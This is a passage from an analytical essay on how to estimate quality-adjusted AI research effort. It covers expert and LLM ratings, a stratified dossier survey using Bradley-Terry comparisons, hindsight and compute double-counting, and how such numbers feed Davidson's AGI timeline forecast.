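Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether citations could replace these experts. *The Metric Tide*, an influential report, found low agreement between citations and peer review, while earlier studies found much higher agreement. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, argue that much of the confusion comes from how analysts make the comparison, especially whether they compare single publications or whole institutions. They favour comparing institutions for the REF. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional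 level* (2020) also compares institutions, using Italy's next assessment, for 2011–2014, which covered 118,036 outputs from 135 universities and research organisations, or about 870 each.

Averages can be much more reliable than the scores that go into them. Suppose two experts each score the same n articles from every institution. Let b be the variance in scores that comes from real differences between institutions, w the variance from differences in quality between articles at the same institution, and e the variance from the experts' personal opinions. The correlation between the two experts' average scores for the institutions is

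R = (b + w/n) / (b + w/n + e/n)

If b is 0.05, w is 0.25 and e is 0.70, the experts' scores for single articles have a correlation of 0.30. With 100 articles per institution, the correlation between their average scores is 0.88, because averaging cancels out most of the personal opinion.

Likewise, estimating effective research effort in a year such as 1995 requires knowing how good that year's papers were on average, but not which ones were good. Two committees could choose entirely different papers for spotlights and still give that year's papers the same average score.

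But if institutions don't really differ (b = 0 and w = 0.30), the correlation stays at 0.30 no matter how many articles the experts read. Averaging makes the scores more precise, but there are no real differences between institutions for the experts to agree about. If average quality in AI has changed little over the decades, two panels' yearly averages could therefore be poorly correlated even though both are nearly right. Traag and Waltman avoid this problem by looking at the size of the differences between methods instead of relying on correlations. They also simulate repeated peer review with a model to show how much the results would vary by chance.

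A university with ten times as many researchers will usually have more good papers by any measure, so totals from two methods will agree even if the methods rank individual papers very differently. The number of AI researchers has grown so much that yearly totals for the field would also look similar under almost any set of quality weights. Comparing averages is therefore a better way to test the weights.

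Averaging also can't remove errors that raters share. *Publishing Without Journals* describes an experiment at the 2017 WSDM conference, in which reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't. Adding more reviewers who can see names wouldn't reduce this bias. Hiding names would help, although an expert will recognise the best-known papers anyway.

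### Comparing work from different decades

NeurIPS review scores cannot show whether AI research is getting better or worse. Under the reviewer instructions from 2014 and 2021, a score of 8 meant a paper was in the top half of accepted NeurIPS papers, so the standard changes as the accepted papers change. Tracking quality over decades requires raters who directly compare work from different decades.

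Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, tried this with Nobel Prizes in 2018. They asked physicists, chemists and life scientists which of two prize-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy gives the example of a physicist who might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then calculated, for each decade, the chance that scientists would prefer a discovery made in that decade.

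According to a passage quoted in Schwichtenberg's *Is scientific progress slowing down*, physicists thought that discoveries in their field had become less important. ArtsJournal's *We're Spending More On Scientific Research* reports that Collison and Nielsen looked at science as a whole and concluded that the most important breakthroughs were arriving at a nearly constant rate. Since the number of scientists and their funding had risen enormously, each scientist seemed to be contributing less.

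Comparing two discoveries is easier than scoring one. Few physicists could put a number on the importance of the Compton effect, but most can say whether they think it was more important than another discovery. Comparisons give less information than scores, though. If every physicist thinks discovery A is more important than discovery B, A wins every comparison between them, whether they think it is 1% more important or 100 times as important. The share of wins depends on both the size of the difference and how far scientists agree, so it can't be used directly as a quality weight.

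Like the Turing Award, Nobel Prizes say little about ordinary research. Collison and Nielsen compared only the few best discoveries of each decade.

Their graph stops at the end of the 1980s because, as they explain in the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes by then, too few for a good estimate. They find the small number suggestive in itself. Clancy reports that before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%.

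One explanation is that recent discoveries are weaker, so committees keep returning to older ones. UnHerd mentions another, that committees have become more cautious and wait to see what a discovery leads to. Returning to older work affects comparisons between decades. If a committee keeps going back to the 1980s, it will eventually reward discoveries it first passed over, and these may lower the decade's average even though its best work is as good as ever.

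A more general objection is that the age of research affects how raters judge it. An old discovery has had decades to prove useful, and today's scientists learned about it from textbooks as students. A recent one may turn out to be just as important, but nobody knows yet. Suppose the quality of research is constant, but work seems 1% more valuable for each year since publication. Raters would then report a decline of about 1% a year, close to the 1.2% that Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply for the ability of American researchers. We could not tell from the raters' scores alone whether the decline was real.

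In AI, hindsight can also work in the other direction. Much of the research on expert systems looks less valuable now than it did in the 1980s, because the field moved on to other methods. Work on neural networks from the same decade looks far more valuable now than it did in 2000. Surveys from 2000 and 2026 could therefore produce opposite ratings of the same 1980s research.

Using only opinions from the time wouldn't solve this. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014 judged papers without hindsight, but they rated them relative to other papers of the time, and their scores for accepted papers did not predict citations. Forecasters need some hindsight to estimate how much research contributed to later progress, but they need the same amount for every year. Leaving out the last five or ten years would help with the most severe problem, that nobody can yet tell what recent work will lead to. For the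 other effects of hindsight, the most honest option is probably to report the trend under a range of assumptions, for example from −1% to +1% a year.

### How many times more valuable?

Quality weights are ratios, and neither a ranking nor a score from 1 to 10 provides them.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism (EA) community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 very different research documents. An app showed them pairs of documents, and they entered how many times more valuable one was than the other. A document's "value" meant the difference it made compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Each rater spent one to two hours on this.

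One rater's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his highest-rated document about 130,000 times as much as his lowest-rated one. Another's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Differences like these also affect the top of the list. If each rater's values had been evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the best of the 15 documents would account for 57% of the total value according to the first rater and 87% according to the second. Stretching or compressing everyone's answers to the same range before averaging them would mean assuming in advance how unequal research is, which is one of the main things a quality adjustment should measure.

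The raters also contradicted themselves. When Sempere put similar comparisons to the same person in a different way, the answers differed widely. For example, someone might say that A is worth 10 times as much as B, and B 10 times as much as C, but that A is worth only 20 times as much as C, when the first two answers imply 100. Sempere takes the results to mean that people in this community may not have developed clear views about the value of different projects.

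Such contradictions are useful, because they show how uncertain a rater is. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, follows up on this experiment and explains how to turn relative judgements into values for individual works. A standard approach is to assume

log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

and choose the values that make the errors as small as possible overall. The typical size of the remaining errors then measures how consistent the rater is.

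Even unbiased errors of this kind can distort an average. If the natural logarithms of a rater's values have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, values that are too high by a factor of 2.7 are as common as values that are too low by the same factor. The high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it, so the average is 65% too high. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 13% too high. If raters know recent research well and old research poorly, they will overestimate the average quality of old research more, which will make the growth of effective effort look too slow.

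Sempere's experiment was small, and its documents were unusually varied. Specialists comparing papers within one branch of AI would probably disagree less. Sempere later ran a similar experiment on AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made in 2018. Moss says a later experiment let raters give a range of values for each comparison. Ranges make it easier to see whether raters hold different views or are unsure.

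### Language models as raters

Experts' time limits how much research anyone can assess in this way. Language models could score every paper in a database at little cost. *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models* (Thelwall, 2025) reviews how well this works. In most of the tests, researchers ask ChatGPT to apply the REF's guidelines and four-star scale.

In one test, Thelwall scored 51 articles in library and information science and had ChatGPT 4o score the same articles. His scores had a correlation of 0.20 with a single set of the model's scores and 0.51 with the average of 15 sets. The correlation reached 0.67 with the average of 30 sets when the model saw only titles and abstracts. That is higher than the r of under 0.3 for reviewers at NeurIPS, but it measures agreement on only 51 articles with one person, who also designed the test.

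A much larger test covered all 34 REF fields. The public data contain average scores for departments, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's score for each article with its department's average. The correlation was positive in every field except clinical medicine (−0.15). It was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 in engineering and the health and physical sciences, and weak in the arts and humanities. In most fields, ChatGPT's scores matched human scores better than citations did.

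These correlations are probably too high. Thelwall warns that ChatGPT may have seen the departments' published results in its training data. The researchers also picked articles only from high-scoring and low-scoring departments, and leaving out the middle of a range strengthens a correlation.

Thelwall thinks the models are guessing at quality rather than measuring it. Titles and abstracts alone often gave better results than full papers, so ChatGPT seemed to rely mainly on what authors claimed about their own work. It may have done badly in clinical medicine because abstracts there tend to report facts without saying why they matter. It could also undervalue unusual research. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,277 articles with departmental REF scores. In many fields, long abstracts and complex language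 were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts'.

Averaging more scores from the same model removes random variation, but not these preferences. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) finds that averaging improves the results, and weighting each possible score by the probability the model gives it improves them slightly further. In the 51-article test, the rise from 0.20 to 0.51 implies that even unlimited repetitions would reach only about 0.65.

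Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that they judge quality well. *APRES* (2026) compares pairs of models that each accept the top quarter of papers, and reports that they can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees were. But models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, just as two committees that both judged papers by counting references would tend to agree.

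Most of the scoring tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may well read papers better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AI now writes better reviews than well-paid human experts. But writing a good review is different from scoring quality accurately, and reviews are themselves hard to judge. Research presented at the Peer Review Congress found that people's ratings of reviews were about as noisy as reviewers' ratings of papers, and that longer reviews received better ratings.

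For a series that covers several decades, the main concern is whether a model applies the same standard to every period. In one study in Thelwall's review, ChatGPT scored 117,650 articles published between 2003 and 2023 and gave slightly higher scores to more recent ones. Research may have improved, or authors may have learned to write abstracts that ChatGPT scores highly. Language models also rate older papers with hindsight. A model that rates a famous AI paper from 2012 was probably trained on thousands of later papers that praise it, and removing the author's name won't prevent the model from recognising it.

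To check for this, experts could score a few hundred of the model-scored papers from each decade. If the model gives papers from some decades higher scores than the experts do, the difference can be used to correct the model's scores, although the result will still reflect the experts' own hindsight.

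## A sample survey of research quality, worked through with numbers

To count effective research effort, we need only the average quality weight in each period, which we can estimate from a sample instead of reading the work of 100,000 researchers. AI Impacts proposed studying a small number of random samples in depth and basing the quality adjustment on them, but nobody seems to have carried out the whole proposal. The nearest precedent is probably the trial in which Sempere had six people compare 15 documents, but he was not trying to estimate an average for a whole field.

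A full design could have six steps:

1. List the researchers active in each period. This list is the sampling frame.
2. Divide the list into groups (strata) by prominence.
3. Draw people at random from each group.
4. Assemble a dossier on each person's work in that period.
5. Ask experts, without telling them the names, to compare each dossier with a fixed set of reference works.
6. Turn the comparisons into quality weights and weight the results back to the whole field.

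Sampling people works better than sampling papers. A random sample of papers is ten times as likely to include someone with ten papers as someone with one, and it cannot include anyone who never publishes.

For the same reason, the frame should combine lists of authors with lists of company staff. Suppose the frame covers 60% of the field, with an average weight of 2.5, and the people it misses have an average weight of about 1.1. The true average for the field is then 1.95, but even a perfect survey of the frame would give 2.5, which is 28% too high.

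The draw has to be random because the best work of a large field will look better than the best work of a small one even if average quality is the same. Clancy makes this point about Nobel Prizes. If weights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of 100 researchers has an expected weight of 5.2, and the best of 1,000 has an expected weight of 7.5.

### Why a plain random sample fails

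Quality is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. In an invented field, 95% of researchers have weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% have weights with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20. The average weight is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95, and the smaller group does just over half of the effective research.

The variance of the weights is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

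0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 20² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (20 − 1)² = 38.1

The standard deviation is therefore 6.17. With 200 dossiers, the standard error of the average is 6.17/√200 = 0.44, or 22% of the mean. The survey's average could easily fall anywhere from 1.1 to 2.8.

Part of the problem is that a plain sample of 200 contains only about ten people from the top group, and the exact number depends on luck. The expected result is 1.57 with six of them and 2.33 with 14.

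Stratified sampling removes this luck by fixing how many people come from each group. If W₁ and W₂ are the groups' shares of the field, the estimate of the average is

q̂ = W₁ × q̄₁ + W₂ × q̄₂

where q̄₁ and q̄₂ are the sample averages in the two groups. Its standard error is

SE = √(W₁² × S₁² / n₁ + W₂² × S₂² / n₂)

where S is the standard deviation within a group and n is the number of dossiers from it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a fixed number of dossiers between groups. Each group should receive dossiers in proportion to W × S, so large groups and varied groups get more.

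In the example, W × S is 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the top group and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for everyone else. The top group should therefore supply about 103 of the 200 dossiers (200 × 1/1.95), and everyone else 97. This cuts the standard error to 0.14, or 7% of the mean. A plain random sample would need about 2,000 dossiers to reach the same standard error.

The exact split has little effect on the standard error, which is almost the same if the analyst draws 100 people from each group. They therefore need only a rough idea of the standard deviations beforehand.

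### Finding the top group in advance

The 7% figure depends on the analyst knowing who belongs to the top group before anyone has read their work. In practice, she would have to guess from citations, prizes, seniority or the opinions of colleagues.

Putting people in the wrong group doesn't bias the estimate, because everyone still has a known chance of selection, but it does make the estimate less precise. If the field has 100,000 members, each of the 97 dossiers from the large group stands for 979 people. If one of those dossiers belongs to an overlooked researcher with a weight of 40, it raises the estimated average by about 0.38, or a fifth.

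The table shows how much accuracy the survey loses if the list of prominent researchers is imperfect. Every row has 200 dossiers, and the last four use Neyman's rule.

| Design | Dossiers from the prominent group | Standard error, share of mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 10 | 22% |
| Two groups, sampled in proportion to their size | 10 | 17% |
| List of 5% of the field that contains the whole top group | 103 | 7% |
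| List of 5% that misses a tenth of the top group | 64 | 11% |
| List of 5% that misses two fifths of the top group | 38 | 17% |
| List of 15% that contains the whole top group | 144 | 11% |

If the list misses two fifths of the best researchers, most of the benefit disappears. A longer list is safer. A list that covers 15% of the field and includes all of the best researchers is as good as one that covers 5% and misses only a tenth of them.

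Language models could help draw up the list. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that conferences use a model to compare submissions in pairs and identify the borderline ones, which would then go to additional human reviewers. Like stratification, this requires only a coarse ordering of the papers. A model that favoured polished abstracts would put some people in the wrong group, but the experts would still set the weights.

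The cut-off for prominence should be set separately for each period. Clancy describes work by Johan Chu and James Evans showing that as a field publishes more papers a year, a new paper becomes less likely to ever be among the 0.1% most cited. A fixed threshold, such as having a paper among the most cited of all time, would therefore make the recent prominent group too small and put good recent researchers in the group that the survey samples thinly.

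### What goes into a dossier

A dossier should cover a fixed period, such as three years, because the survey measures research done in that period rather than over a whole career. It would contain the person's papers, code and datasets from those years, a description of what they did on each project, and an estimate of the share of their working time spent on AI.

Credit for each paper has to add up to one across its authors. Suppose a field keeps producing one paper per researcher per year, but teams grow from two authors to six. Each researcher then appears on six papers a year instead of two. If every author gets full credit, the average researcher's weight triples, although output per person hasn't changed. Dividing credit equally among authors avoids this, and descriptions of who did what would allow a fairer division.

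An assistant could rewrite each dossier to the same format and length, leaving out names, employers, venues and citation counts. Experts will still recognise famous work, but most researchers in a random sample aren't famous.

Much of the material on academics is public, but the analyst would need to interview company staff, and many people will refuse. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general.

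Refusals can bias the average. If the top group in the invented field responded 69% as often as the field as a whole, it would make up 3.45% of the respondents to a plain survey instead of 5%. The estimated average would be 1.66, or 15% too low. A stratified survey corrects for this by giving the top group its true share, whatever its response rate. It can't correct for differences within a group, such as when the busiest and best members of the top group are the ones who refuse.

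### Comparing dossiers with reference works

*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), a paper on educational assessment, builds on the idea that people are better at comparing things than at scoring them. Comparisons are also less sensitive to drifting standards. If experts become stricter over a long project, their scores will fall, but they can still prefer the same dossier in each pair.

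Researchers in many fields use this method, from studies of consumer taste to the evaluation of language models. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes the common difficulty as getting a stable ranking from incomplete and noisy comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each item i a strength vᵢ and assumes that

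P(i beats j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)

An item with a strength of 4 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 80% of comparisons. The analyst looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

Doubling every strength leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so setting the scale also requires reference works whose weights stay the same throughout the study. Each reference would be a dossier in the same format as the others. Experts would compare dossiers from 1990 and 2020 with the same references, which would put both periods on one scale. About a dozen references from different decades, with weights from 0.1 to 100, would probably be enough.

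Suppose experts compare a new dossier ten times with a reference of strength 1, and it wins eight times. They also compare it ten times with a reference of strength 8, and it wins three times. The most probable strength v is the one that makes the expected number of wins equal the observed number:

10v / (v + 1) + 10v / (v + 8) = 11

The solution is about 3.7. For the same opponents, it depends only on the dossier's total number of wins, here 11, not on which of the two references it beat more often.

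#### Choosing the pairs

Comparisons between closely matched items are the most informative. If an item has a probability p of winning, one comparison adds p × (1 − p) to the statistical information about the logarithm of its strength. This is 0.25 when the items are evenly matched and less than 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. After k comparisons between evenly matched items, the standard error of the log strength is roughly 2/√k, which is about 1 after four comparisons and about 0.5 after 16.

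It therefore makes sense to start with a reference from the middle of the scale, then move up after a win and down after a loss. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* reports that adaptive schemes like this achieve the same reliability with fewer judgements.

Other projects suggest how many comparisons are enough. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,271 short arguments and 13,952 comparisons, so each argument appeared in about 22. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), in which language models compare papers, recovers a good ranking from less than 2% of all possible pairs. That percentage doesn't carry over to a smaller sample, because 2% of all pairs gives each paper about 20 comparisons in a sample of 1,000 papers but only about four in a sample of 200.

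These counts assume that the comparisons are independent. If one expert compares the same dossier with 20 references, all 20 answers depend on her opinion of that dossier, so at least two experts should share the work.

#### From strengths to weights

A strength from the Bradley-Terry model is not yet a quality weight, because a dossier's share of wins also depends on how far experts agree. The reference works offer a way to correct this. Let

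P(i beats j) = qᵢᵃ / (qᵢᵃ + qⱼᵃ)

where q is the quality weight and the exponent a describes how sharply experts distinguish between works. If a reference with a weight of 10 beats a reference with a weight of 1 in 99% of comparisons, the odds are 99 to 1 and a is about 2. A dossier that beats the lower reference in 80% of comparisons has odds of 4 to 1, so its weight is √4 = 2. Without the correction it would be 4.

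This requires someone to decide that one reference is worth ten times as much as another. A panel could do so by asking how many times more valuable one work is than another, the kind of question Moss discusses. Sempere's raters disagreed greatly on such questions, so the references' weights could be badly wrong. But a dozen works are few enough for a panel to study closely and discuss, and every dossier would then share the same scale.

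### Weighting back to the field

The sample overrepresents the top group, so in the invented field a plain average of the 200 weights would be about 10.8, more than five times the true mean. Each dossier must count in proportion to the number of people it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number of dossiers from that group. This is about 49 for the top group and 979 for everyone else. If people also differ in the share of their time they spend on AI, the analyst should multiply each person's weight by that share before averaging.

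Suppose the field's 100,000 members each spend half their time on AI research. Together they supply 50,000 researcher-years per year. Multiplying by the average weight of 1.95 gives an effective research effort of 97,500 researcher-years per year.

Suppose that 20 years earlier the field had 10,000 people, also working half time, with an average weight of 3. Their weighted effort was 5,000 × 3 = 15,000.

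| | Earlier period | Later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10-fold |
| Researcher-years per year | 5,000 | 50,000 | 10-fold |
| Average quality weight | 3.00 | 1.95 | 0.65-fold |
| Effective research effort | 15,000 | 97,500 | 6.5-fold |

Headcount grew by 12.2% a year and effort by 9.8%.

If each average has a standard error of 7%, their ratio has a standard error of about 10%, and the 95% interval for growth in effort runs from 5.3-fold to 7.9-fold. The whole interval is below the tenfold growth in headcount, so the survey would show that effort grew more slowly. With plain random samples of 200, the interval would run from about 3.5-fold to 12-fold. That range includes tenfold, so after reading 400 dossiers the analyst still wouldn't know whether average quality had fallen.

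The growth figure also stays fairly accurate if the panel misjudges how much better the top group is. An average of 3 in the earlier period would result if the same two kinds of researcher existed then and 10.5% of the field belonged to the top group. The number of top researchers would then have risen from about 1,050 to 5,000, or 4.75-fold, while the number of other researchers rose 10.6-fold. Growth in effort must lie between these two multiples, however much better the top group is.

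| Average weight of the top group | Effort, earlier period | Effort, later period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,700 | 72,500 | 7.4-fold |
| 20 | 15,000 | 97,500 | 6.5-fold |
| 40 | 25,500 | 147,500 | 5.8-fold |

Quadrupling the top group's weight doubles the estimated effort in the later period but reduces estimated growth by less than a quarter. A forecaster who needs only growth can therefore tolerate a lot of disagreement about how exceptional the best researchers are.

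### Errors that average out

The previous section suggests that experts will make large mistakes about individual dossiers. If these mistakes are independent and equally likely to raise or lower a weight by a given amount, they make the average less precise but don't bias it. If they also vary as much as the true weights do within each group, the standard error rises from 7% to 10% of the mean.

If three experts read each of the 200 dossiers, this would fall to about 8%. If one expert read each of 600 dossiers, it would fall to about 6% for the same reading time. To estimate an average, it is better to read more dossiers than to read the same ones more often, unless assembling the extra ones costs too much.

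However, a survey with one reader per dossier can't measure how far experts disagree, and the analyst needs to know this because even unbiased errors in ratios inflate an average, as the previous section explained. If the errors in the natural logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the average is too high by a factor of

exp(σ² / 2)

With σ = 1, this is 1.65.

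The inflation cancels out of the growth rate if it is the same in both periods, but experts probably know recent work better and so rate it with less error. If σ is 1 for the earlier period and 0.5 for the later one, the measured averages are 4.95 and 2.21 instead of 3 and 1.95. Effort then appears to have grown 4.5-fold instead of 6.5-fold.

Analysts can correct this error by having two experts rate the same dossiers independently. The differences between the experts' log ratings have a variance of 2σ², so a standard deviation of 1.41 implies σ = 1, and the analyst can divide the average by 1.65. Analysts should do this calculation separately for each period. The correction depends on the errors being roughly normal on the log scale, and it doesn't remove mistakes that both experts share.

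### Hindsight

Hindsight can cause a mistake of that kind. Suppose every expert overvalues the earlier period's work by 1% for each of the 20 years between the periods. The measured average for the earlier period is then 3.66 instead of 3, and effort appears to have grown 5.3-fold. If every expert undervalues the earlier work by the same proportion, effort appears to have grown 7.9-fold. This range is as wide as the sampling interval above, but reading more dossiers will not narrow it.

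AI Impacts mentioned hindsight bias in the same list as its proposal, but about a different question. It had the impression that neuroscience had contributed very little to AI, and warned that this impression might come from hindsight bias.

Hindsight also makes research look more unequal. If ten equally able groups try ten equally promising methods and one works, a fair judge at the time would have given each group a weight of 1. Looking back, experts may give the successful group 10 and the rest zero. The average is still 1, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 3, so the average from a random sample of 200 such dossiers would have a standard error of 21%. The stratified design wouldn't help much unless the analyst put the successful group among the prominent researchers, which she probably would.

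Giving each period the same amount of hindsight would limit the bias. A dossier on work from 1990 could include reactions and follow-up research up to 2000, and one on work from 2010 could include them up to 2020. An assessment done in 2026 then couldn't cover work published after 2016. This method would only partly work, because an expert who reads a 1990 paper on neural networks can't forget what happened to neural networks later.

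The experts' age may also matter. Clancy discusses the possibility that scientists now cite more old work because the workforce is ageing and older scientists know older papers better. Older experts might favour old dossiers for the same reason. If the analyst assigns dossiers at random, she can compare the ratings of older and younger experts. A difference would show that at least one group is biased, but both could be biased even if their ratings agree.

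A measure that doesn't depend on opinion would be a useful check. Clancy reports that Staša Milojević counted how many different topics appear in every 10,000 topics taken from the titles of scientific papers. The number generally rose during the twentieth century, but the rise slowed after the 1970s and has recently begun to reverse. The same count for AI would show whether the field's range of topics has narrowed, but not whether quality has fallen, since thousands of researchers moving to language models would narrow the range even if their work was excellent.

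### If quality means results

A more basic objection is that using the survey could make forecasters' reasoning circular. Forecasters often test whether progress is getting harder by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of research effort. If experts judge quality entirely by results, adjusting effort for quality turns it into a measure of progress, and forecasters would be comparing progress with itself.

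Suppose AI technology improved 6.5-fold over the 20 years while headcount grew tenfold. Experts who look only at results will conclude that the average researcher contributed 0.65 times as much in the later period. Quality-adjusted effort then grew 6.5-fold, the same as the technology, so returns to research are 1, as they would be however much the technology had improved.

At least two explanations fit the same facts. Researchers may have become less able on average, or they may have been just as able but faced harder problems. In the second case, effort really grew tenfold and returns to research were about 0.8. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors concluded that sustaining technological progress takes more and more research. Weighting researchers by their results would make that finding impossible, because every decline in results per researcher would count as a decline in quality.

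To correct for this, experts would compare what each researcher achieved with what a reference researcher would have achieved in the same years, with the same knowledge, tools, data and computers. A weight of 2 would mean that the person achieved as much as two reference researchers would have in the same position. Someone who made a small advance on a very hard problem could then get a higher weight than someone who made a large advance on an easy one.

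This helps only if experts can judge how hard a problem was, and solved problems tend to look easy. Experts might also estimate the difficulty from what other researchers achieved at the time. They would then be comparing each person with her contemporaries, so the average weight would be about 1 in every period and quality would be constant by construction. If they judged by results instead, research productivity would be constant by construction.

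Researchers who worked in both periods offer a partial check. Suppose some of them were 1.5 times as good as their average colleague in the earlier period and twice as good in the later one. If their own ability had not changed, average quality fell by a quarter. But their ability surely changed with age and experience, so the analyst would need many such researchers, at different career stages, to separate that change from the change in average quality.

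### Counting computing power twice

The other objection is that quality weights can count computing power twice. A model of AI progress usually includes computing power as a separate input, but part of any researcher's results comes from the computers she uses, and that part may also raise her quality weight.

The error can be large under the production function that Douglas and Verstyuk use, which has exponents of 0.2 for computing power and 0.8 for labour. If computing power per researcher rises 1,000-fold while the number and ability of researchers stay the same, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.2, or about 4. Experts who judge by results will say the average researcher has become four times as good. If a forecaster then puts both the extra computing power and the higher quality into the formula, predicted output rises by a factor of 4 × 4^0.8, or about 12, instead of 4.

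AI researchers think computing power has mattered a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that the previous decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs, including researcher effort, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents considered all five important, but thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most.

The answers can't be used to divide the credit, because the questions involved changes of different sizes. Respondents had to imagine half as much researcher effort, but for computing they had to halve the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had fallen 100-fold, this meant imagining a tenfold fall, a change by a factor of ten rather than two. Individual answers also varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

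Asking experts what a reference researcher would have done with the same computers avoids double counting in principle, but the experts would need to know how much computing power each researcher had, which companies often keep secret. If a dossier mentions 10,000 chips, experts can also tell that the work is recent and comes from a rich company, which defeats much of the purpose of removing names.

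Ability and computing power are also hard to separate because companies give the most chips to the researchers they consider best. If able researchers nearly always have large computers, experts have few chances to see what they achieve without them, or what ordinary researchers achieve with them. Using thousands of chips well is a skill, so removing everything that depended on the chips would also remove some of the researcher's contribution.

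For each dossier, the same experts could judge both how much difference the work made and how much a reference researcher would have done with the same resources. If average quality falls 2% a year on one measure and stays constant on the other, the conclusion depends on the definition of quality, and the analyst should report both results.

### Expert hours and cost

The only measured time for a similar task comes from Sempere, whose raters spent one to two hours on 15 documents, or four to eight minutes per document. An in-depth reading would take much longer. If two experts each spent an hour reading a dossier and half an hour comparing it with ten references, each dossier would take three expert hours and yield 20 comparisons. An assistant might need a full day to assemble each dossier.

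| Hours of work | Two periods (400 dossiers) | Five periods (1,000 dossiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reading and comparing | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Ten experts setting the weights of the references | 80 | 80 |
| Assistants assembling dossiers | 3,200 | 8,000 |

Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes, or nearly $190 an hour. If experts are paid at that rate and assistants $50 an hour, the sample survey would cost about $400,000 for two periods and about $1 million for five.

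Finding enough experts looks possible. If each gives ten hours, covering five periods would take about 300 experts. Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 working addresses and got a 15% response rate. Far fewer people would agree to ten hours of work, but even 3% would be about 550 volunteers.

Most of them would know little about the early decades, however. The median respondent to that survey had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so people who remember the research of the 1980s would have to come from elsewhere, and some of the best judges have died. A sensible start would be a pilot covering two fairly recent periods, with perhaps 20 dossiers from each group. The 40 dossiers would cost a little under $40,000 and would show how much weights vary within each group and how far experts disagree, which the analyst needs to know before deciding how many dossiers to pay for.

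## What forecasts do with the number

A better count of AI researchers would matter a lot to some forecasts and very little to others. Davidson's 2021 forecast for Coefficient Giving depends on the field's growth but barely on its size. Forecasts of whether AI could rapidly improve its own software depend even more on growth, and on which researchers the forecaster counts.

### Failures measured in researcher-years

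Davidson treats AI research since 1956 as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers his estimate of that chance after every failure. If the first trial had a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the chance that the next one succeeds is

p = 1 / (N + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. N failures halve the estimate when v = 1, and N/2 failures halve it when v = 0.5.

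Davidson mostly uses v = 1. When a trial is a calendar year, his central value for N is 300. He chose it by considering how long other ambitious technologies took, and describes the arguments for it as fairly weak. By the end of 2020, after 64 failed trials, p had fallen from 1/300 to 1/364.

The chance of success by a later date is one minus the product of the yearly chances of failure, as Epoch AI explains. With v = 1 the product simplifies, and the chance of at least one success in the next T trials is

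T / (N − 1 + n + T)

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, this is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%.

Davidson then redefines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, which requires a new value of N. He judges the calendar-year forecast reasonable for a field that grows 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014, and sets N so that such a field gets the same forecast as before. A field growing at this rate has about 4.2 trials a year, so N is nearly 1,270.

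AI has grown faster than that. Davidson's central assumption is 11% a year, because the 2019 AI Index found that peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by an average of 11.4% a year over twenty years. At 11% there are about 10.5 trials a year, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 and the next 16 years as 40, which raises the forecast to 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

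| Growth in total researcher-years | Ordinary years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% |

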